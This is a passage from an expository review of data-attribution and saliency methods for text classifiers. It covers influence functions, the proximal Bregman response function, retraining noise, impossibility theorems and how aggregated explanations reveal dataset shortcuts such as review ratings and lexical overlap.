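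In the overlap figures for both tasks, deleting the median word changed the ranking least, so the methods agree that words with extreme scores matter and disagree mainly about the direction. Gradient times input probably got the direction wrong in Bastings and colleagues' planted tests on BERT, so the disagreement on the inference task may come from errors in the word scores. The agreement on the sentiment task doesn't prove either method right, since both depend on gradients of the same model.

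### Removing one example from a deep network

Removing a single example is a harder test, and the results are much worse. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with the effects of retraining, using several image datasets and one small table of flower measurements. It used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

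On the flower data, the network was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so an inexact Hessian can't explain the low correlations there. The correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

For a typical image of a handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.82 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.19 with ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier. With the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. They fell when Basu and colleagues checked training examples with unremarkable scores instead of the 100 with the highest scores. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

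The ImageNet result is partly due to a flaw in the test. When the researchers trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of examples for a more reliable comparison. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures used in such tests, and a later literature review credits them with tracing part of the fragility to the design of the evaluation.

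### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Starting point: retraining begins from random parameters, while the formula assumes a small move away from the trained ones. A neural network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
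- Damping: adding λ to the Hessian has the same effect as penalising any move away from the trained parameters.
- Unfinished training: if the original run stopped early, further training without the example also improves the fit to all the other examples, and this changes predictions too.
- Linearisation: the formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- Solver error: methods such as LiSSA only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

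In the neural networks they tested, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. This was also true of a small transformer trained to predict the next word, where unfinished training contributed most. Bae and colleagues argue that the starting point, damping and unfinished training make the calculation estimate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than introducing mistakes into it.

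To compute the PBRF for a training example z, start from the trained parameters θˢ and find the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's output for training input xᵢ. The first term uses the Bregman divergence, D, to measure how far that output has moved from its present value, and so keeps the model's outputs on the training set close to what they are now. The second term favours a worse fit to z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their present values. Together, the terms describe how this particular model would change if it had to fit z somewhat less well while its training-set outputs and parameters changed as little as possible.

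We can extend the five-number example to show the difference. We fit a single parameter θ to 500 values that average 4, but stop training early, at θ = 3.5. If we then remove a value of 10 and train to the end, θ rises to 3.988. Almost all of that 0.488 rise comes from finishing the training, and removing a high value should lower θ. The PBRF (with λ = 0) and the influence formula, −6.5/500, both give a shift of −0.013. Compared with retraining, the formula would seem to get even the sign wrong, although it isolates the effect of the missing value better than retraining does.

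Bae and colleagues removed 20 training examples, one at a time, from digit classifiers and compared the influence estimates with three kinds of measured effect. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from θˢ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
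| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on 20 examples. Still, the estimates were overall almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch and mostly good at approximating the PBRF.

Whether this vindicates influence functions depends on what the user wants. The PBRF is a sensible way to find mislabelled examples or to see which examples the present model depends on, but it doesn't show whether the model would have learned the same habit without an example. For a shortcut, the leave-one-out effect wouldn't reveal much either. If we removed any one of the hundreds of IMDB training reviews that contain a high score, the others would still link high scores to the positive label. We would need to estimate the effect of removing the whole group, and the formula is less accurate for that. Bae and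 colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from the approximation a major lesson of recent work. A low correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining can mean that the scores are bad estimates, that they are good estimates of something else, or that the measured effect is mostly noise.

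### Noise in retraining and error in the Hessian

Two training runs on the same data give different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution methods should predict the whole distribution of models that training could produce. They call the leave-one-out test "not broken, just noisy".

The effect of removing one training example can be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Suppose a classifier's confidence in a prediction varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and removing one example lowers the average by 0.01 points. To distinguish that effect from chance at two standard errors, we would need about 320,000 runs with the example and as many without it. A drop of 6 points, like the one Han and colleagues found after removing 1,000 sentiment examples, would be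 detectable in a handful of runs. This difference in effect size largely reconciles their encouraging result with Basu and colleagues' discouraging ones.

A score that estimates only the change in the average prediction can also rank a training point too low. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

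Unrolled scores provably approach influence-function scores even if the loss isn't convex, provided that training continues long enough and settles in a local minimum. On a regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The proof justifies using influence functions on neural networks better than the original derivation does, though it still assumes that training has finished.

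The quality of the Hessian does matter if the target is the average over many runs. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (*Better Hessians Matter*, 2025) trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They drew 100 random halves of the data, retrained 50 times on each and checked how well the influence scores ranked the halves by their average effect. Scores from the exact Hessian were the most accurate or close to it. Accuracy fell with each simplification, and EK-FAC came near the bottom and K-FAC last. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025) improved the scores by using EK-FAC as the starting point for a more accurate iterative calculation.

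The first simplification, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the most worrying for classifiers that stop training early. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network itself, and K-FAC and EK-FAC both build on it. In Hong and colleagues' networks, which started from random parameters, this step caused 72% of the total loss in accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, and 5% after 1,000. Han and colleagues trained BERT for three passes, but BERT starts from pretrained parameters, so the 72% figure may not apply to it.

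### Removing a property from the corpus

All these tests check whether removing an example changes the output, not whether the top examples contain the property the model needed for its prediction, which is what a person reading the list hopes to see. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026 using language models with GPT-2's architecture, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that had the property. Each test used a correct sentence and one or more incorrect alternatives, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the tests that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, which suggests that the full model passed because it was trained on the removed sentences. They then computed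 influence scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

Filtering had a strong effect on some patterns. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had little effect on facts. The full models correctly recalled only about a fifth of the facts that their corpora supported, and filtering lowered this share by 3 to 4 points. That left 52 usable facts for the model trained on a general corpus and 261 for one trained on Wikipedia.

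Sindlinger and colleagues tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of 5 million sentences. They ranked each sentence by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence and its influence on the incorrect one. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and gives rare words more weight. The table gives the best result from any of the three influence methods:

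| Property | Example (correct / incorrect) | Top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
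| Facts, general corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same type | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest overall. Even 26% is far above chance, because very few of the 5 million sentences name both entities in a given fact. But usually seven or eight of the top ten sentences for a fact did not state or even suggest it.

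BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and comparing them amounts to searching for "himself". The same comparison hurts BM25 on facts, where it searches for "France" and ignores "Paris". Its results there improved substantially when it used only the correct sentence. Still, the reflexive results show that when a property is tied to one word, searching for that word can work much better than computing gradients.

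The influence methods often needed the comparison too. For reflexives and for words that need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant examples. This is a serious limitation, because someone trying to explain an unexpected prediction usually has no second text that differs only in the property responsible.

Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the misses. For facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten on the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, while 19% named both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. They blame scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. For grammar, many of the misses were related to the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself".

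Kowal and colleagues argue that using a single test example as the query biases influence scores towards shared words and phrasing. They replace the example's output with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as malicious behaviour. In their experiments on data that makes language models misbehave, removing the top-ranked examples reduced misbehaviour most when the ranking used the concept. The user has to name the concept first, so the method helps less when the cause of a prediction is unknown.

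### Influential examples that lack the property

A sentence without the property may still have affected the model. Dai and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 15 grammatical patterns, using five language models of about 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside all sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these 60,000 sentences and retrained the models with the same starting parameters and data order, which eliminates much of the noise between runs.

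For every pattern and every model, removing the sentences with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked most similar to the tests had a smaller effect. Removing the high-influence sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

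These results mean that Sindlinger and colleagues' percentages understate how well the scores find examples that matter. But reading influential sentences may not reveal a shortcut, because they don't always visibly contain what the model learned from them. Dai and colleagues also computed each ranking from several hundred test pairs at once, so their experiment is better evidence that influence scores work for a general ability than for a single prediction.

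### Do different methods pick the same examples?

The choice of method would hardly matter if several methods ranked the training examples the same way. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. They applied the methods to 35 fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 training documents for each.

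Schoenegger and Roth found moderate agreement between methods within a family and low agreement between families, across models. Rankings by gradients and by embeddings were almost unrelated. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier compared methods on BERT and found much higher correlations between simple gradient methods and those that use the Hessian, but only modest ones between gradient and similarity methods. Schoenegger and Roth found the same pattern with considerably lower correlations, and they warn that classification may differ from the text generation they studied.

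Schoenegger and Roth also measured whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Some pairs of methods did well on this measure even though their rankings barely correlated, which Schoenegger and Roth take to mean that one method may still substitute for another. This conclusion seems too generous for anyone who reads the top-ranked documents. The test fits a separate predictor for each query, and that predictor can reverse the first method's order. It can therefore be accurate even when one method's top documents are near the bottom of the other's ranking.

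Low agreement between methods makes a list of "influential examples" hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. It does not show which method is wrong, since a document can resemble the test text without having affected the model.

### Which results apply to text classifiers?

Apart from Han and colleagues' experiments and the earlier comparison on BERT, the evidence comes from image classifiers, small regression problems and language models that generate text. The models that Sindlinger and Dai and their colleagues trained are similar in size to BERT, so size isn't the main obstacle to applying this evidence to text classifiers. The noise in retraining and the gap between the PBRF and leave-one-out effects should also occur in text classifiers, since they come from how neural networks are trained, not from the task.

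The percentages for grammar and facts probably don't apply to BERT classifiers. Those language models learned everything from the corpus that the methods searched, whereas a BERT classifier learns a great deal before it sees any labelled examples. Influence scores for the labelled data can't trace a prediction back to that earlier training. But a classifier has only a few possible labels, and the words tied to a shortcut such as a film rating are closer to Sindlinger and colleagues' easier patterns than to their facts.

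Their use of paired sentences suggests a way to focus influence scores on one part of the input. For the film review that Ross and colleagues edited, one could compute the scores with the original 7/10 and again with 4/10, keeping the label the same, and rank the training reviews by the difference. The scores of reviews that matter only because they praise the acting should then mostly cancel out. To try this, one must already suspect that the rating affects the prediction.

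A classifier also makes the scores easier to check. Its owner can retrain it without the few hundred highest-scoring examples, retrain it again without a random group of the same size and label mix, and compare the two models' confidence in the original prediction. At ten minutes a run, five runs for each group would take less than two hours. If confidence falls clearly further without the high-scoring group, those examples mattered to the prediction.

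## Why does an accurate explanation of one prediction say little about the dataset?

If a retraining check of this kind succeeds, and changing the highest-scoring word also changes the prediction, the classifier's owner has good reason to trust both explanations of that prediction. But the owner may still learn very little about the training data from them. Friedman and colleagues therefore call the output of such methods "local, qualitative hints". They object that the methods neither identify features of the dataset nor measure how strongly any feature correlates with the label.

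They state this objection briefly and illustrate it with two heatmaps. They also concede that saliency and influence scores are hard to compare fairly with their own method, because the scores don't define an explicit feature whose correlation anyone could check. The objection holds up well, but it combines several problems with different causes. All of them remain even if every score is accurate, meaning that it correctly gives the slope, the share of the output or the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to give.

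### A correlation needs counts

Take 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, of which 40 contain a high rating such as "8/10". Here are two datasets that fit this description:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with a high rating | 38 | 20 |
| Negative, with a high rating | 2 | 20 |
| Positive, without one | 462 | 480 |
| Negative, without one | 498 | 480 |
| Odds ratio | 20.5 | 1 |

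In dataset A, the odds ratio is (38/2) / (462/498), or about 20.5. In dataset B it is 1, so a high rating carries no information about the label. This could happen if many reviewers quoted someone else's score to disagree with it.

Suppose a classifier trained on one of these datasets predicts "positive" for a review that ends with "8/10", and an accurate explanation gives the rating the highest score. If the classifier was trained on dataset A, it probably learned the association from the 38 positive reviews. But a BERT classifier trained on dataset B could give the same result. BERT may have learned during pretraining that "8/10" is praise, and forty reviews with evenly divided labels might not be enough to undo that.

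In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether highlights stay on the words that predict the label in the data. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote female, male and non-binary versions of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his aunt". The classifier had to identify the version. Since "heart" occurs equally often with each label, it can't predict the label by itself.

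In the harder of their two datasets, Wilming and colleagues changed only the words that referred to the subject of the sentence. BERT classifiers reached 90% to 99% accuracy on it, but most explanation methods put less than a quarter of their total score on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best. The share rose when they retrained or fine-tuned BERT's embeddings, and it was much higher still for a small network with no pretraining. They conclude that biases from pretraining affect the highlights.

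The small network also has far fewer layers than BERT, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Errors in the methods probably also account for some of the misplaced score. Still, these results show that a highlighted word may be uncorrelated with the label in the classifier's training data.

The size of an attribution score doesn't show how strong a pattern is in the dataset either. In a review full of praise, the rating might account for very little of the change in the output, even in IMDB, where the odds ratio for high ratings is about 83.

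### Different functions can have the same scores

A list of scores also leaves open how the model would treat a slightly different text. Let a be 1 if a review contains a high rating and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for words of praise. Here are three possible models, explained for a review that contains both, with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Model's output | Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | Plain gradient at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) |
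|---|---|---|---|
| ab | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½ |
| (a + b)²/4 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ¼ |

Integrated gradients divide the output equally between the rating and the praise in all three models. In the first model, ab, the slope with respect to a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages ½. In the second, (a + b)/2, the slope is ½ throughout. Yet a rating without praise has no effect in the first model and produces half the full output in the second. The plain gradient differs between these two models but is the same for the first and third.

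*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem applies to every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the approach behind KernelSHAP, have both properties.

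The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to some distance δ and the others stay fixed. The user relies only on the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising output and a falling one. Whatever rule the user follows, the success rates it can guarantee for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%. A coin toss reaches that limit without using the scores, because it is right 50% of the time for each behaviour.

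If a model has a single feature, completeness makes that feature's score f(x) − f(b), which depends on the output at only two points. Let the baseline b be 0 and the input x be 1. One possible function is f(x) = x. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. The feature gets a score of 1 under both functions, but raising x slightly above 1 increases the first output and decreases the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

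The proof needs two conditions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about. Otherwise the function has no room to bend between the two. The feature must also be able to take a range of values.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that have the chosen behaviour near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and for them all the common methods correctly recover the model's behaviour.

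A BERT classifier plausibly meets both conditions if we are asking about the effect of replacing one word with another, but the theorem doesn't cover replacing a word with the baseline.

The guarantee is also about the worst model in the set, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average cases too. They used a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. For a suitable choice of baseline, the sign of the score did not match the direction of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

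Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every test, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at determining whether the output was sensitive to a feature, or whether to increase or decrease the feature to raise the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets. The researchers did no experiments on text, so we don't know how often integrated gradients would mislead someone about a text classifier.

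The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It always accurately predicts the effect of a small enough change, but swapping a word is rarely a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead. They calculate that, under certain assumptions about how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model relies on a ten-pixel watermark. A word has far fewer sensible replacements, so a user can try several in seconds. That would show how the model treats this review, but not how it treats others or how often the word occurs with each label in the training data.

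### Highlighted words are not a feature

Measuring a correlation with the label requires a specific feature, and a highlighted word can be an example of several. If "8" has the highest score in a review that ends with "8/10", the feature could be the number 8, any score of 7 or more, or any kind of final verdict. Each of these has a different count in the dataset. In IMDB, Friedman and colleagues found 51 training reviews with phrases like "10 out of 10" and 40 with phrases like "my vote is eight", all of them positive. Another 33 contained a low letter grade, and all were negative. The reader of the heatmap has to decide whether "8/10" belongs with these other phrases.

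Lexical overlap is a harder case because highlights can't show it. Every word of every hypothesis in HANS also occurs in the premise. For example, the premise might be "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A classifier that only checks whether the premise contains each hypothesis word has to use all five words of the hypothesis and their matches in the premise. A classifier that works out who paid whom also needs nearly every word. Accurate highlights could therefore look much the same for both, even though only the first classifier wrongly answers "entailment".

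More accurate scores wouldn't help, because saliency gives each token one number, and overlap is a relation between tokens in two sentences. Han and colleagues make a similar point about natural language inference in general, where the label depends on how words and phrases interact. They argue that a saliency map can show which inputs were important to the model but not why.

Even a reader who suspects overlap would have to choose among several versions of it. McCoy and colleagues describe three rules that a classifier could learn from MNLI, each a special case of the one before:

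| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that break it | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

All three rules wrongly predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept", so an explanation of that one mistake can't show which rule the classifier followed. The difference matters because the BERT classifier that McCoy and colleagues tested correctly classified 49% of the pairs in which the hypothesis was a clause after "if" or a similar word, but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

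Friedman and colleagues' two heatmaps have the same limitation. Each highlights the five highest-scoring tokens in an SNLI pair that BERT misclassified. Deleting a prepositional phrase corrected the prediction in each pair, but the researchers identified that phrase through a grammar learned from the dataset, not through the highlights.

### What the model uses and what the data contain

Saliency scores describe the model, and a model does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. For example, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found a feature with an odds ratio of 10 in MNLI that neither BERT nor RoBERTa used. An accurate explanation would give such a feature little or no importance. A developer who relied on explanations would not know that the correlation was in the data, where the next model might learn it.

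Conversely, a model can depend heavily on a feature that has no correlation with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. The label Y is 1 or −1. One feature, X₂, is noise independent of Y, and the other is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model computes X₁ + X₂, which cancels the noise and recovers the label exactly.

Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3. The higher score goes to X₂, which is unrelated to the label, while X₁, the only feature that correlates with the label, gets a negative score. Both scores are accurate because the model adds the two features.

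Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to interpret the reading. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give to such variables. According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can all assign importance to suppressor variables.

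Something similar could easily happen in film reviews. A score of 4 is good out of 5 and bad out of 10, so a competent classifier has to use the scale. If both scales are equally common in positive and negative reviews, "out of 5" has an odds ratio of 1. An accurate explanation would still highlight it in a review that gives the film "4 out of 5", because changing the 5 to a 10 should change the prediction.

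Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the explanation methods, because people want to use them to check data. It seems fairer to say that the methods describe the function correctly and that users draw the wrong conclusion about the data. In either case, they are right that users must know how the features are related in the training data before interpreting the scores, which limits how much the scores can teach them about that data.

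### Influential examples without base rates

Influence functions also have these problems, even though they rank the training examples themselves. For a test review that ends with "8/10", the ten most supportive training examples might all be positive reviews with high ratings. Dataset A contains 38 such reviews and dataset B contains 20, so either dataset could supply all ten. A top-ten list doesn't include the base rates, which are how common the feature is in the whole dataset and how often it occurs with each label.

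The size of an influence score can even be misleading about the strength of a correlation. Take a very simple classifier that gives any review with a high rating a probability of being positive equal to the share of such training reviews that were positive. These are its real leave-one-out effects:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with all 40 reviews | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| After removing one positive review | 94.9% | 48.7% |
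| After removing one negative review | 97.4% | 51.3% |

Removing a supporting example has ten times as much effect in dataset B, which has no correlation, as in dataset A, which has a strong one. In dataset A, each of the 38 positive reviews is nearly redundant because the classifier learns the same thing from the other 37. The two exceptions, negative reviews with high ratings, have by far the largest effects. Someone who sorted the examples by absolute influence would see these two first and might guess that high ratings go with negative labels.

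Someone who read far enough in from both ends of the ranking would eventually notice that dataset A has very few opposing examples with high ratings and dataset B has many. But they would be counting reviews by hand, and a text search would count them faster.

The reader also has to find the pattern, which can be harder than in the earlier examples from Han and colleagues. The pair "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price" supported the same prediction, but few readers would connect price caps with a manager encouraging a secretary.

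Han and colleagues replaced this kind of reading with a measurement. They plotted every training pair's influence score against its overlap and fitted a curve. A larger coefficient means high-overlap pairs are more common at both extremes of the ranking. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for test pairs from HANS and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs from MNLI. When they added a negation to the hypotheses of HANS pairs that had been entailments, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053.

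These coefficients measure how the training examples that matter to a prediction vary with the test pair, which is useful for studying the model. They can't be measuring a correlation in the training data, because those data were the same throughout. They also don't show whether overlap decided the prediction, since the coefficient in HANS was almost identical whether the classifier predicted entailment or non-entailment. Computing the coefficient also requires specifying overlap beforehand.

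Han and colleagues call finding an artifact among the most influential examples "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the model exploited it. It may not even be necessary, since Dai and colleagues found that sentences without a grammatical pattern can help a language model learn that pattern.

### How much does a model reveal about its data?

The best objection to this argument is that a trained model summarizes its training data. Training leads a model to use whatever predicts the label, so a feature the model uses is more likely than an arbitrary one to be correlated with the label. An accurate explanation of one prediction is therefore evidence about the dataset, though not a measurement of it.

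In some cases, an accurate explanation of one prediction is strong evidence about the dataset. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, every classifier learned the shortcut they planted. A nonsense token has no meaning for BERT before it is trained as a classifier, so if an accurate explanation shows that such a token decided a prediction, the token most likely predicted the label in the training data.

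The evidence is weaker if the model could have another reason to use the word. As an invented example, suppose datasets A and B are equally likely, and an accurate explanation would highlight the rating 90% of the time for a classifier trained on A and 60% of the time for one trained on B. Seeing the highlight raises the probability of dataset A from 50% to only 60%. If the second figure were 3%, as it might be for a nonsense token, the probability would rise to 97%. A highlight is therefore good evidence of a correlation only if it would be unlikely without one. Many of the words that people worry about, such as ratings, names and negations, already mean something to a pretrained model.

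The same data can also produce quite different models, which limits how well any one model summarises its data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 BERT classifiers on MNLI, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

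Accurate explanations of a swapped pair could therefore show that one classifier relies heavily on overlap and another relies on it much less, even though both were trained on the same data. Explaining more predictions would give a better picture of one classifier, but it wouldn't remove the variation between classifiers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features, such as ratings and praise. Equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders, and when they do, no single ranking that orders every pair of features can match all the models.

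An explanation of one prediction can raise or lower the probability that a correlation exists in the dataset, by an amount that depends on what else could have produced the explanation, but it can't give the correlation's odds ratio. If the explanation highlights "8/10", one can then count how often "8/10" appears in the dataset under each label.

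## Can many local explanations be combined into evidence about a dataset?

A researcher has to think of checking "8/10" before counting how often it appears under each label. A highlighted word in one review may suggest it, but the highlight may also be a quirk of that review, and nobody can read the highlights for 25,000 reviews. Researchers have therefore tried to combine many explanations automatically. This reduces the risk of drawing conclusions from one unusual prediction, but any further benefit depends on how they combine the scores and which texts they explain.

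### Averaging scores and counting top words

The simplest approach is to score the words in many texts and average each word's scores, either over the texts that contain the word or over all texts, counting a missing word as zero. The two averages can rank words differently. Suppose a rating appears in 1% of reviews and scores 0.8 on average where it appears, while "but" appears in half of them and scores 0.05. Over the reviews that contain each word, the rating scores 16 times as high as "but". Over all reviews, the rating averages 0.008 and "but" averages 0.025. The first method can put a word at the top because it scored highly in the only text that contained it, and the second can give a low rank to a rare word that the classifier uses as a shortcut.

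Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, used the second kind of average on a BERT classifier that detects toxic Wikipedia comments. They scored words by the L2 norm of the gradient, kept the five highest scores in each toxic training comment, and listed the ten words with the highest averages, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. They then inserted each listed word into 10,000 non-toxic comments, which raised the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 41 percentage points. Ten words chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 31 points, and a published list of 13 identity terms raised it by 6. Masking the words from these three lists in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34, 22 and 12 points, respectively.

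So averaged saliency scores can find words that a model relies on, and in this test they worked better than a word-label statistic. But the average doesn't show whether a word is a shortcut or ought to matter. An ordinary insult would pass the same test, and a good classifier should react to insults.

### Comparing two datasets

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, try to make this distinction by comparing datasets. They reason that "great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Their method has three steps:

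1. Average each word's importance to a BERT classifier over a dataset, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset, put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract. Words that are important only in the first dataset are suspects.
3. Replace each suspect with near-synonyms, such as "loaf" for "bread", and keep the words for which this changes the classifier's accuracy enough.

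They measured importance by attention, though integrated gradients gave similar results. Three annotators then judged each word in sample sentences, and a word counted as a shortcut if it did not determine the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that passed:

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
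| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages rise at almost every step, but they measure whether people consider a word irrelevant to sentiment, not whether it correlates with the label. The kitchen list includes many brands, such as Cuisinart and Pyrex, but the annotators' answers don't show whether reviews that mention Cuisinart are unusually positive. The Yelp row is even weaker evidence about its dataset. The classifier for that row was trained on SST-2, so it can't have learned to use "burgers" or "patio" from Yelp's labels.

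Comparing datasets also requires a second dataset without the shortcut. If reviewers on another website also typed their scores, "10" would be important in both datasets, and the subtraction would class it as genuine. The opposite error, classing a genuine word as a shortcut, happens with "delicious" because it matters in restaurant reviews but rarely appears in film reviews. Step 3 is meant to remove such words.

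The method's best result comes from a dataset with a known correlation. Earlier researchers had taken biographies of surgeons and physicians and removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gendered words would predict occupation. Six of Wang and colleagues' top ten words were gendered, and their top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words on the earlier researchers' list.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, object that a word can be useful in every dataset and still mislead a model, as "good" does in "This movie is not good". They rank the words of a text by integrated gradients and mask them one at a time, from least to most important, until the prediction changes. The words left just before the change form a pattern, such as "don't like" for the negative label. They then look for each pattern in a second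 dataset that has labels.

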